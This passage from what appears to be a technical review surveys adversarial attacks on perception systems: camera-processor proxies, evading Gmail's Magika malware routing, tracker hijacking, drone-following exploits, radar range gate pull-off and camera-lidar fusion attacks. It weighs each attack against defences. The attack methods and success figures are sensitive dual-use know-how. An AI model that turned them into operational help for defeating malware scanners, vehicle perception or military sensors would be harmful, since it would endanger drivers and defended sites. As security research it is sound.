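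A proxy can closely match a function's values and still get its slopes wrong. For example, if a processing step returns x + 0.01 sin(200x) and its proxy returns x, their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, which no one would see in an image. But the step's slope varies between −1 and 3, while the proxy's slope is always 1, so an attacker using the proxy will move in the wrong direction wherever the real slope is negative. Training the proxy on ordinary photographs does little to correct this, because it rewards matching the step's output on images that contain no adversarial pattern. A noise filter, for instance, may treat such a pattern quite differently from the texture of a wall.

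Phan and colleagues fixed this by retraining the proxy on attacked images. For each image they wanted to attack, they used the current proxy to compute several adversarial versions of varying strength, ran these through the real processor and recorded the outputs. They then trained the proxy further on these input-output pairs, which included examples of how the processor treats adversarial patterns close to the images in question. Using the retrained proxy raised the attack's success rate by more than 12% at every strength they tried.

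Phan and colleagues used the proxy for both the forward and backward passes, which had worked badly for Athalye and colleagues, and ran the real processor only to collect training data and check the final result. Their success suggests that a proxy can be used for the whole calculation if the attacker corrects it against the real hardware at the right points. This method suits an attacker whose access to the hardware is slow or brief. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) also trains a network to imitate an ISP whose gradient is unavailable, to combine attacks on the ISP with image scaling.

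### Fooling one camera and sparing another

With a proxy for each of several processors, an attacker can ask for more than a wrong label. Phan and colleagues looked for a change δ that makes the pipeline f with the targeted processor return a chosen label t, while the pipelines fᵢ with other processors keep giving the same answer as before. They minimised

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

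where L measures how far a pipeline's output is from the desired one. The classifier was the same throughout. The table shows how often the attack worked on the targeted processor and how often it also fooled the others, including two simple processors written in software.

| Targeted processor | Attacker's aim | Targeted processor fooled | Other hardware processor fooled | Software processors fooled |
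|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | Fool it | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% and 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | Fool it | 94.4% | 34.3% | 14.5% and 18.7% |
| Myriad 2 | Fool it and spare the rest | 92.2% | 4.3% | 0% and 0% |
| Mali-C71 | Fool it and spare the rest | 93.8% | 4.8% | 0% and 0% |

The headline figure of 92% comes from the third row. A stricter count also requires every other pipeline to keep its label and nearly the same confidence. By that count, the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time on the Myriad 2 and 88.9% on the Mali-C71.

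In these tests Phan and colleagues added the change directly to the raw sensor file, which an outside attacker can't do. In a second experiment, closer to a physical attack, they displayed altered pictures on a monitor, photographed them through one of two lenses, and trained the proxy to imitate everything from the screen to the finished image. The attack fooled the camera about 90% of the time with the targeted lens and less than 10% with the other. Under the stricter count, the success rates were 82.6% and 83.9% for the two lenses.

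In the same experiment, when Phan and colleagues optimised against the classifier alone, the pictures on the monitor succeeded 0.1% of the time. When they included the camera in the optimisation, the rate rose to as much as 95%. The successful patterns were easier to see, but they stayed within the same limit on the size of the change. A buyer who tested the finished system only with patterns optimised against the classifier would have wrongly concluded that the camera removes the threat.

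Phan and colleagues placed the monitor squarely in front of a camera on a tripod and trained the proxy on the same images they later attacked. A painted drone constantly changes its distance and angle, and the attacker doesn't choose the background, so the 90% figure doesn't predict results in the field. In the field, too, an attack result is specific to the combination of lens, processor and network tested. If a supplier changes the camera, or perhaps only the processor's settings, the buyer can't assume that earlier attack results still hold. A system that passes a test with a laboratory camera may fail with the one used in service.

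Fitting two different cameras and raising a flag when their results disagree might help detect these attacks. Attacks on one hardware processor fooled the other only about a third of the time when the attacker neither tried to fool the second processor nor tried to avoid fooling it. But an attacker could also adapt the formula above to fool both, and Phan and colleagues did not test how often that would work.

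### Camera processing as a defence

*All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) proposes a defence meant to remove attacks through camera processing. A neural network first converts the incoming colour image back into something like raw sensor readings. Two processors each turn these readings into a colour image, and the classifier receives a weighted average of the two images. One processor is a neural network trained to leave adversarial patterns out. The other is a conventional chain of steps, including colour balance and contrast enhancement, and has no usable gradient.

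The defence kept accuracy at 66% against a standard attack that could change each pixel by about 4 of 255 brightness levels. That attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Zhang and colleagues then tried what they called a "super-white box" attacker, who also knew the defence and could compute gradients through its neural parts. Accuracy fell to 2% with only the neural processor in place but stayed at 64% with both processors, and they credited the conventional processor for the difference.

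Gradient masking would produce that result. The attacker had no gradient for half the defence and used no substitute. When Zhang and colleagues used BPDA, accuracy fell from 64% to 14%, though the six other defences they compared all scored under 7%.

In response, *All You Need is RAW* introduces a randomised version of the defence, which adds noise and passes the image through the whole process up to about 20 times, with the number of passes chosen at random for each image. Accuracy under BPDA rose to 39% but fell by a few points against most of the other attacks. The paper's main results table lists this 39% alongside the original version's scores against the other attacks, so the row combines results from two versions of the defence.

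The original version of the defence mostly failed against an adaptive attack, and the test of the random version was weaker. Zhang and colleagues argue that randomness makes it hard to build an accurate proxy, but they describe no attack that averages gradients over many random draws, which Athalye and colleagues had used against random defences three years earlier. They also did not retrain a proxy on attacked images, although Heide had just helped to show that this works on sealed hardware. The conventional processor consists largely of functions from public software libraries, so it should be easier to imitate than a Mali-C71. Until someone tries these attacks, 39% is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy the defence would keep.

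### What secrecy buys

An attacker who cannot query the system or buy the same processor can optimise a single pattern against many plausible versions of the unknown processing step. Croft (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, found that the choice of face detector, which finds and crops the face, could cut an attack's success rate by up to 78%, while the interpolation method used to shrink the image had little effect. Transforming the image during optimisation, to make the pattern less dependent on any one form of processing, improved transfer by up to 27%.

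*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this approach works against a system whose processing is secret. The target was Magika, a Google neural network that identifies file types, which Gmail used to help decide which specialised malware scanner should inspect an attachment. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. Google had published the network, so the attack was white-box. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files of each type tested, and the files still worked.

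With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues then sent a malicious PDF through the real service to their own account, and it was delivered. Besides fooling Magika, they had to get past older file-type checks and remove the .pdf ending, because Gmail sent any file with that ending to the PDF scanner whatever Magika returned. They demonstrated the attack on the complete system once, and the 90% success rate is for the component alone.

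A further experiment tested how much Google could gain by running a private version that differed from the public one. Simply retraining the network with different random numbers cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 35% when the attacker changed 10 bytes. An attacker who trained several networks and fooled all of them at once regained most of the lost success rate.

Secret preprocessing did somewhat better. Nasr and colleagues shifted the three segments that the network reads by up to a few hundred bytes and kept the positions secret. This greatly weakened attacks computed on a single substitute network. But an attacker with enough computing power to train up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own guess at the positions, reached a success rate above 90% again. The attacker could reduce the number of substitutes needed by sending test files and using the system's classifications to narrow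 down the positions.

The secret positions had few enough possibilities for an attacker to cover with guesses, so Nasr and colleagues replaced them with a cryptographic key. Before the network reads a file, one round of the AES cipher uses the key to scramble each block of 16 bytes, and the network learns to classify the scrambled bytes. Changing one byte of the file then changes several bytes of the network's input, in a way that depends on the key. An attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Scrambling a file took less than a microsecond, and Google deployed the defence in Gmail.

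Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the key and the network can still succeed, as can one who sends enough queries to the real system. They found that more rounds of the cipher made the network much less accurate, and they doubt that the method would work on tasks with subtler patterns than file types. Recognising a vehicle in an aerial photograph is probably such a task, because it depends on relationships between neighbouring pixels, which scrambling destroys.

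Keeping the key secret would also be harder for a military system than for Gmail, which runs on Google's own servers. A drone or ground sensor carries its key into the field, and an enemy who recovers the device intact may be able to extract the key. Because the network was trained on bytes scrambled with one key, replacing a captured key means retraining the network and updating every unit that used the old key.

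## A tracking filter behind an object detector

Resizing and camera processing mostly handle one image at a time. A tracker uses many, so it can keep following an object that the detector misses for a few frames. In tests on self-driving car perception, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks that only made the detector miss a vehicle usually left the vehicle's track intact. But an attack that exploited the way the tracker corrects its errors had to fool the detector for only two or three frames.

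### Predict, match, correct

The tracker in these tests gives each object its own Kalman filter, a method that predicts an object's state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The state here is the position p of the box's centre and its velocity v, in pixels per frame. The tracker repeats three steps for every frame:

1. **Predict.** The filter moves the object on by one frame's travel, so the predicted position is p⁻ = p + v.
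2. **Match.** The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the detector's boxes. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. It then picks the pairing with the best total overlap and rejects any pair below a set threshold.
3. **Correct.** If the matched box has its centre at z, the filter adds Kₚ(z − p⁻) to the predicted position and Kᵥ(z − p⁻) to the velocity.

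If nothing matches, the filter skips the third step and carries on with its prediction.

The gains Kₚ and Kᵥ determine how far one measurement shifts the position and velocity estimates. The position gain is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the predicted position and N is the noise variance that the designers expect in the detector's boxes. A filter tuned for a noisy detector therefore reacts slowly. The filter infers velocity from the gaps between predicted and measured positions, because the camera does not measure it. An attacker who controls one measured position can thus change both estimates.

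Two thresholds control when tracks begin and end. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes a track only after a longer run of frames without a match. Jia and colleagues' main settings were 6 frames to create a track and 60 to delete one (0.2 and 2 seconds at 30 frames a second), which they took from earlier tracking research. They note that deployed systems usually use smaller numbers.

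### Why erasing detections rarely works

To delete an existing track by hiding the object, an attacker has to hide it for 60 consecutive frames. If frames were independent, an attack that worked in 98% of frames would fool 60 given consecutive frames about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰), and one that worked in 90% would do so about 0.2% of the time. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98%, because fooling 59 frames out of 60 is not enough. The best road-test result they knew of was about 70%.

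In practice, an attack's successes tend to come in runs, and one run of two seconds deletes the track even if the attack fails the rest of the time.

An attacker can exploit the creation threshold much more easily. Suppose a painted pattern hides a drone in 90% of frames, again independently. The detector would then take about ten hours on average to find the drone in the six consecutive frames needed to create a track. The pattern would therefore almost always prevent a new track, even though it would almost never delete an existing one. Jia and colleagues attacked only objects that already had a track, but someone who paints a drone before take-off can hide it from the first frame onward. Their results therefore probably overstate how much a tracker would protect a base.

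### Hijacking a track

Tracker hijacking, an attack by Jia and colleagues, keeps the track active but sends it in the wrong direction. In one frame, the attacker makes the detector drop the object's real box and return a similar box slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the predicted box enough to match, so the filter corrects towards it and estimates a false velocity. The attacker then hides the object from the detector for a few frames while the track drifts away.

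In this example, a stationary object has a box 60 pixels wide, and the tracker uses a position gain of 0.5, a velocity gain of 0.3 and a matching threshold of 0.3. A real filter recalculates its gains in every frame, but constant gains are enough to show the effect. The false box is 20 pixels to the right of the predicted box, so their overlap is 40/80 = 0.5.

| Frame | Detector returns | Predicted position | Position after the frame | Velocity |
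|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False box at 20 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | Nothing | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | Nothing | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | Nothing | 28 | 28 | 6 |
| 5 | Real box at 0 | 34 | 34 (no match) | 6 |

In the fourth frame after the false box, the real object returns, but its overlap with the prediction is only 26/94 = 0.28, so the tracker treats it as a new object. If the object had returned one frame earlier, the overlap would have been 0.36, and the attack would have failed because the filter would have pulled the track back to 14 and reversed its velocity.

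A bigger shift works faster. The false box can be up to 32 pixels away and still match, and a shift of that size gives the track a velocity of 9.6 pixels per frame. Erasing the detection in one frame is then enough, so the whole attack takes two frames.

After a successful hijack, the real object has no track until the detector has found it six times in a row, while the old track continues as a phantom for up to two seconds. Jia and colleagues describe how this could endanger a car: the phantom of a parked vehicle may appear to cut into the lane and trigger an emergency stop, or the track of the vehicle ahead may appear to leave the road. In a drone-warning system, 0.2 seconds without a track would rarely matter by itself. The phantom could do more harm, because a camera or weapon steering by it would turn away from the drone.

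### Working backwards from the tracker

The matching step has no useful gradient, but the attacker doesn't need one. The tracker's input is only a short list of boxes, so the attacker can work out which box would do the most damage and then optimise the image against the detector alone. Jia and colleagues write the first task as

max over δ of M(box + δ, track), subject to M ≤ λ

where δ is the shift, M is the cost of matching the shifted box to the track, and λ is the highest cost at which the tracker still accepts the match. A second condition keeps the false box overlapping the adversarial patch, since a patch affects nearby detections most easily. The program moves the box step by step in the chosen direction, runs the real tracker each time, and keeps the last position that still matches.

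The second task is an ordinary white-box attack on the detector. Its objective has one term that removes the real box and another that creates the false one at the chosen position. After the first frame, the attacker can drop the second term and only erase the real box. Unlike BPDA, this approach requires no smooth substitute for the tracker, and it could work for any later stage that the attacker can run and that takes only a few numbers as input.

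### The test and a later correction

Jia and colleagues sampled 100 clips at random from a public set of driving videos and picked 20 by hand, ten for each of the two dangerous situations. The detector was YOLOv3. They counted an attack as successful if the real object's box no longer matched any existing track after the attack stopped.

Hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average. One frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. With three frames, hijacking succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only erased the object. The erasing attack worked when the car carrying the camera turned while the object was hidden, so that the object reappeared away from its predicted position.

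These tests were digital, and *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jia and colleagues obtained the near-100% figure by setting the positions of the false boxes by hand instead of making the detector produce them. When Ma and colleagues generated patches by the method in the earlier paper's appendix, hijacking succeeded 20.69% of the time on video and never in physical tests. The original figure therefore describes how easily the tracker fails once an attacker controls its input, not whether an attacker can gain that control.

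### Hijacking with a screen on a real car

Ma and colleagues found that the two terms of the objective interfered with each other. The object disappeared when the weight on the false box was low, and either little changed or several boxes appeared when it was high. They instead switched between two goals, first adjusting confidence scores until only the false box remained, then refining its position and shape. They also searched for the most sensitive place on the vehicle's rear for the patch, which in a comparison raised the success rate from 20% with random placement to 85%.

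On recorded video, the new attack succeeded 98.1% of the time across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames on average. The attacker knew the detector fully but needed to know only one thing about the tracker, the overlap at which it accepts a match. Trackers tend to use similar values for this threshold, so keeping the rest of the tracker secret gave little protection.

For the physical tests, Ma and colleagues mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car and played a video advertisement. One frame contained a pattern that moved the detector's box around the car, and three more contained a pattern that hid it. They filmed five clips while driving towards the car in each of 72 combinations of angle, light and background, then ran the footage through the detector and tracker of Baidu's Apollo driving software. The attack succeeded in 79% of clips. When they fed the displaced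 tracks into a driving simulator, most runs ended in a collision or a needless emergency stop, though the paper gives the average rate as 84.4% in one place and 77.5% in another.

The attack needs a screen because the pattern has to change from frame to frame, which paint can't do. A truck could carry a monitor more easily than a small drone could. The 79% figure also depends on the attacker having the detector's weights and on the camera coming within a few metres of the screen, off to one side. In a surveillance aircraft's camera, the same screen would cover only a few pixels.

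### Fooling the matching step by movement

An attacker may not need to fool the detector at all. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, had one person walk so that the tracker gave that person's identity number to someone else. The tracker minimises the total distance between boxes and predictions, so it swaps two people, a and b, whenever

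d(a, B) + d(b, A) < d(a, A) + d(b, B)

where a and b are the detected boxes, and A and B are the boxes predicted for each person's track. The attacker can hurry up behind the target and then stop abruptly. The filter assumes steady motion, so it predicts that the attacker has gone on to about where the target is. Wang and colleagues got round the missing gradient by minimising the left-hand side of this condition, which is smooth, instead of differentiating the matching algorithm.

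In simulation, the attack always succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of SORT, a simple tracker. The same paths worked 45–93% of the time on five other trackers. Real people using two rules of thumb, without computer guidance, succeeded at most 45% of the time.

The table compares three trackers that both groups tested. The walking results are for a fixed surveillance camera and two people who look alike. The figures in brackets in the last column show how often identities got mixed up without an attack.

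| Tracker | False boxes on recorded video | Computed path in simulation | Real walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 99.4% | 89% | 40% (12%) |
| BoT-SORT | 98.8% | 74% | 6.5% (4%) |
| StrongSORT | 97.5% | 84% | 0% (0%) |

StrongSORT adjusts its filter to the detector's confidence and compares the objects' appearance. A tester who used only volunteers on foot would have concluded that it was immune, but the computed paths and false boxes both defeated it most of the time. The attack may also work well against military surveillance, because vehicles can stop and start as easily as pedestrians and similar vehicles often travel together.

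### Drones that follow a person

Many small drones follow one person with a neural network that compares each new image with a reference picture. In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) hijacked single-object trackers of this general kind in 92% of attempts, within 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked the distance control behind the tracker. The drone keeps its distance by holding the box that the tracker draws around the person at a constant size. A pattern printed on an umbrella makes the tracker lock on to a small part of the umbrella instead. If the box shrinks to half its proper size, the drone has to halve its distance to restore that size.

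They tested three commercial drones, whose software they did not know, in ten flights each. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights. The DJI Neo crashed in 60% and the HoverAir X1 in 80%, though both normally follow at about 2 metres. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones. On recorded video, that design had averaged 18.2% against trackers other than the one it was made for, on a strict measure that averages over several thresholds for box size and confidence. A buyer relying on this component-level score would have underestimated the danger to the system.

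### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to delete unmatched tracks sooner, which removes phantoms faster but weakens the protection against erasing real objects. Jia and colleagues tried a deletion threshold of five frames, and hijacking still took two to three frames on average. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding an object in each frame, independently of the others, it has a 59% chance of hiding it throughout any given five frames and so deleting its track. With a threshold of sixty frames, the corresponding chance is 0.2%. Ma and colleagues suggest considering each track's confidence, but have not tested this.

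Other defences look for implausible tracks. PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement matches its label. Ma and colleagues got past it 98.8% of the time, because a hijacked car still moves like a car. PercepGuard flagged 60.7% of the umbrella attacks, but only 2.8% once Xie and colleagues had included the check in their optimisation. VOGUES, a stricter check that also looks at body pose, still caught 52.4% of the adapted attacks, but it also flagged 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas.

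A second sensor can help if the fusion relies mainly on it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, hijacking still worked 76.8% of the time when the camera was the main sensor, but lidar often corrected the error when it was the main sensor. *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* (2025) proposes combining detections from several vehicles before they reach the Kalman filter, so that one attacked camera has less influence.

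More elaborate trackers can add new weak points. ByteTrack has a second stage that tries to match leftover tracks to low-confidence detections, to recover partly hidden objects. According to *TrackShield* (2026), an attacker can flood this stage with low-confidence false detections and keep phantom tracks alive while the first stage looks normal. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) examines whether a Kalman filter mitigates an attack that multiplies detections.

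### What differs for radar

Range gate pull-off, a technique in electronic warfare, closely resembles hijacking. A tracking radar checks for each echo in a short time window, the range gate, around the predicted delay. The target carries a jammer that returns a copy of the radar's pulse, captures the gate, and then gradually increases the delay. Each extra microsecond adds 150 metres to the apparent range. Once the gate is far enough from the target, the jammer can keep transmitting to maintain the false track or, as *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) explains, switch off and force the radar to search again.

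This attack requires a transmitter with precise timing rather than paint or a screen. Many radars also measure velocity directly from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. A radar can detect when a drifting false range doesn't match the Doppler shift, so some jammers falsify both together. A rotating search radar may update a track only once every few seconds, so a single false measurement can steer the track for much longer than it would at 30 frames a second.

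Radar trackers also tend to match measurements by statistical distance instead of box overlap. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) used this method with a Kalman filter. Its gate computes rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the gap between measurement and prediction and S is the covariance expected for that gap, and rejects measurements for which the result exceeds a 99% threshold. S grows with every missed measurement, so the gate widens while the object is hidden. In the worked example, a gate that widened from 26 to 40 pixels would have accepted the returning object at 34 pixels, and the hijack would have failed. But a wider gate also accepts false measurements from further away, and in the 2021 tests a consistent series of false lidar detections passed the gate.

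A radar tracker can also model the deception. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (2024) describes one that estimates how much range the jammer has added and corrects for it. The correction depends on the jammer behaving roughly as the model assumes, but some jamming methods adjust the pull-off according to how often it has succeeded, without knowing anything about the tracker.

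## Camera and lidar attacked together

Designers who rely on sensor fusion as a defence assume that at least one sensor stays correct. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, call this the core assumption of fusion in self-driving. RAND, a US research institute, claims that fusion lowers the risk to military systems too. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested the assumption with a single object whose shape affected both the camera and the lidar, which times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

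Suppose an attack makes each of two sensors miss an object in 30% of runs. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it in 9% of runs. In general,

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

If one cause produces both misses, the last factor approaches 1 and the result approaches 30%.

The fusion rule also matters. A system that reports an object when either sensor detects it would miss 9% in the independent case. But if an attacker can also create a phantom in each sensor 30% of the time, the same rule reports a phantom in 51% of runs. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces phantoms to 9% but raises misses to 51%. Disagreement between the sensors doesn't show which one is right, so a correct sensor helps only if the system has some basis for favoring it.

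Rule-based fusion runs a separate network for each sensor, then combines their detections using hand-written matching and priority rules. Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, the two open-source driving systems that Cao and colleagues studied, work this way. Learned fusion uses a neural network to combine the sensors' information, often before either sensor has produced its own detections.

### One shape for two sensors

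Stickers change an object's colour but barely affect lidar, and nobody had shown that the lasers used against lidar could also fool a camera network. An object's shape affects both. Cao and colleagues started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the points that define its surface. In simplified form, they looked for the shape S that minimises

average over positions of [camera confidence(S) + lidar confidence(S)] + λ × roughness(S)

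with a limit on how far any point may move. The roughness term keeps the object printable and ordinary-looking.

Adding the confidence scores of the camera and lidar networks avoids the fusion rule, which has no usable gradient. If neither network detects the object, no rule for combining their detections can recover it. Cao and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the object.

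The gradient has to pass from each score back to the shape, so the attack used differentiable rendering. This calculates how the object would appear in the image, where laser rays would strike it, and the derivatives of both. A shared set of coordinates keeps the two views physically consistent.

The lidar side has one more obstacle. Many lidar networks take in summaries of small cells of space, such as the number of points in a cell or their average height. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small movement usually changes nothing. A smooth alternative divides each point among the eight nearest cells, with the weight

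w = (1 − |Δx|/L)(1 − |Δy|/W)(1 − |Δz|/H)

where Δx, Δy and Δz are the point's distances from the cell's centre and L, W and H are the cell's dimensions. Adding up the weights gives a smooth count. In a cell one unit wide, a point that lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, although the true answer is 1.

Cao and colleagues replaced the straight slopes with a steep S-shaped curve, which gives almost exactly 1 for this point but still has a slope near the cell wall. In a test on 20 scenes, making the curve ten times gentler cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 75%, and making it ten times steeper cut the rate to 60%. A gentle curve probably gets the cell summaries wrong, while a very steep one has almost no gradient, like the real step.

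Most of the attack's success came from using gradients. The gradient-based attack hid the cone in 100% of scenes. Random dents of similar size hid it in 8%, and a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate shapes by trial and error, hid it in 9% after trying twice as many shapes. A tester who used only gradient-free search would have reported that the system was fairly robust.

### From recorded scenes to a simulated crash

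| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, bench or toy car added digitally to 100 recorded scenes | Camera and lidar | Detected in every scene | Missed in 91–100% of scenes |
| Full-size printed cube, real car | Lidar only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone on a miniature road, newer lidar network | Camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
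| The same cone, older lidar network | Camera and lidar | Detected at 16 of 20 positions | Missed at 17 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a closed-loop driving simulator | Camera and lidar, simulated | No collisions in 100 runs | Collisions in all 100 runs |

In the recorded scenes, Cao and colleagues paired each of two lidar networks with each of two camera networks. They placed the object 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour, and moved no point on its surface by more than 2 cm along any axis. All four pairs missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91–97% of scenes.

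They computed a separate shape for each scene from its image and lidar data. An attacker could collect this data in advance on a known road, but probably not for a military vehicle that chooses its own route. However, a cone from these tests also worked on the simulator's road, so the shape doesn't depend entirely on the background.

A toy car made to fool one combination of camera and lidar networks fooled the other combinations about 75% of the time on average. This probably overstates how well the attack would transfer to an unknown system, because there were only two networks per sensor and eight of the twelve pairings of source and target combinations share a network.

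The physical tests were more limited. Cao and colleagues lost access to their lidar-equipped car early in the project, so the full-size test used a cube, an older Apollo network and no camera. On the miniature road, the cone was at the equivalent of 3–3.5 metres, too close for even a correct detection to prevent a collision at 25 miles per hour. The older lidar network, paired with its camera counterpart, also missed the ordinary cone at four of the 20 positions. At the other 16, the pair missed the altered cone 14 times.

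In the simulator, Apollo drove the car at 30 km/h. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so a tracker would have had no detection to start a track from. The 100 runs used one cone on one single-lane road and differed only slightly in timing and path, so they are more like one scenario repeated 100 times than 100 different scenarios.

The attacker had full knowledge of the networks, except in the transfer tests. No test combined a full-size printed object, both real sensors and a car making its own decisions. The results make such an attack plausible, but printing errors, sensor noise and motion could have combined effects that the separate tests would not reveal.

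Cao and colleagues also tried simple defences. The best one smoothed the camera and lidar data, cutting the attack's success rate to 66% without reducing detection of the ordinary cone. They had not adapted the attack to this defence, so an attacker who knew about the smoothing might succeed more often.

### When a network does the fusing

Cao and colleagues did not test learned fusion. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues attacked a fusion network called MMF with a coloured object on a vehicle's roof. They optimised one object per dataset to hide any vehicle that carried it. In *AdvMTO* (2026), Cui, Tan and colleagues attacked two newer fusion networks, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, by changing a traffic cone's colours and shape. Both attacks were white-box and digital.

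The table shows how often the vehicle or cone went undetected. For single-sensor attacks, Tu and colleagues optimised against one sensor's branch of the network but still showed the object to both sensors. Cui and colleagues put the altered cone in one sensor's data and an ordinary cone in the other's.

| Fusion network | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMF, KITTI recordings | 26% | 8% | 33% |
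| MMF, Xenith recordings | 43% | 10% | 43% |
| BEVFusion | 24% | 64% | 82% |
| DeepInteraction | 100% | 28% | 100% |

The DeepInteraction result is the clearest evidence against relying on one correct sensor. Its lidar data showed an ordinary cone, but changing only the front camera's image hid the cone every time. BEVFusion was more vulnerable through lidar, so a buyer can't assume that the same sensor is the weak one in every fusion network.

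Adding a sensor can also make a system easier to attack. On the Xenith recordings, an attack on a detector that used only lidar hid 24% of vehicles. With a camera added, an attack on the lidar branch hid 10%, but an attack on both sensors hid 43%. On the KITTI recordings, the camera gave the same protection against a lidar attack, and the combined attack did about as well as the attack on lidar alone.

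Tu and colleagues traced some distant phantom vehicles to the fusion step. The network attaches image features to lidar points that lie in the same direction, so an error of a few pixels can attach features from the rooftop object to a point far behind it. Adversarial training combined with denoising of the image features cut the share of hidden vehicles from 43% to 4%, but the share of attacks that created phantoms fell only from 12% to 8%.

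Cui and colleagues also adapted the 2021 shape attack to the newer networks. The adapted attack hid the cone from BEVFusion 3% of the time and from DeepInteraction 73% of the time, compared with 81% and 100% for their own attack. The 3% result is weak evidence that BEVFusion resists shape attacks, because the adapted attack had to find one shape for all scenes, while Cao and colleagues had computed one per scene. When Cui and colleagues used their own method to change only the cone's shape, BEVFusion missed the cone 60% of the time.

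These networks also use past lidar sweeps, which makes them easy to test wrongly. BEVFusion combines the current sweep with nine earlier ones, taken as the car moved. When Cui and colleagues calculated how the cone would have looked in each sweep, the attack succeeded 82% of the time. When they copied the cone's points from the current sweep into the earlier ones, the rate fell to 59%. The lower rate would have made the network look safer only because the test data were unrealistic.

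*Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a black-box method that designs objects using only the confidence scores from camera and camera-lidar detectors, so an attacker may not need the network's weights.

### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues, who did not attack radar, suggested that adding it might make the attack harder, but expected that changes in shape could affect radar too. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, including a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues used objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once. A third sensor therefore does not guarantee protection, although the attacker has to satisfy more constraints with one object. Radar wavelengths are thousands of times longer than those of lidar, so a dent that scatters laser light may barely change a radar echo.

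An untouched radar also can't help much if the network relies mostly on the camera. Zhou and colleagues found that camera disturbances harmed object detection more than radar disturbances did, and the gap was wider in networks that estimate distance. In one of these networks, the weakest vertical motion blur raised the average error from 2.0 to 7.2, while removing 70% of the radar points raised it only to 2.1.

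### Checking whether the sensors agree

A consistency check looks for objects that one sensor reports and another does not. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes using such a check against mirrors, which can make lidar report a phantom object or miss a real one. A thermal camera pointed at the phantom would record only the background temperature. The paper also warns about false alarms. At night, an ordinary camera may miss a real obstacle that lidar detects, and a simple check would then discard the obstacle as a phantom.

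Such a check works only if at least one sensor stays correct. It would not have caught the altered cone, because the attack made both sensors miss it and show a clear road.

An attacker can also create false agreement between the camera and lidar. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted a false object into the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points at the same place, which fooled a fusion model in 85.5% of 400 recorded scenes. Khan simulated the effects of an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer on the data and did not build either device, so the figure does not account for the difficulty of aligning and timing them against a moving target.

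The frustum attack needs to tamper only with lidar. A single camera measures direction much better than distance, so an attacker can move a lidar object along the camera's line of sight and it will still match the image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that the attack fooled all eight perception algorithms tested, including camera-lidar fusion, without access to their internals. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) proposes a stricter check that compares how objects relate to each other in the two sensors' data. In its case studies, the check flagged a pedestrian and a van that an attacker had moved away from the car. These examples show that the check can catch a simple shift, but a harder test would let the attacker choose a shift that also preserves those relationships.

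Evidence from adaptive attacks is scarce. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that studies recommending fusion as a defence gave no evidence that it would stop a coordinated attack. Zhou and colleagues recommended consistency checks but did not test any.

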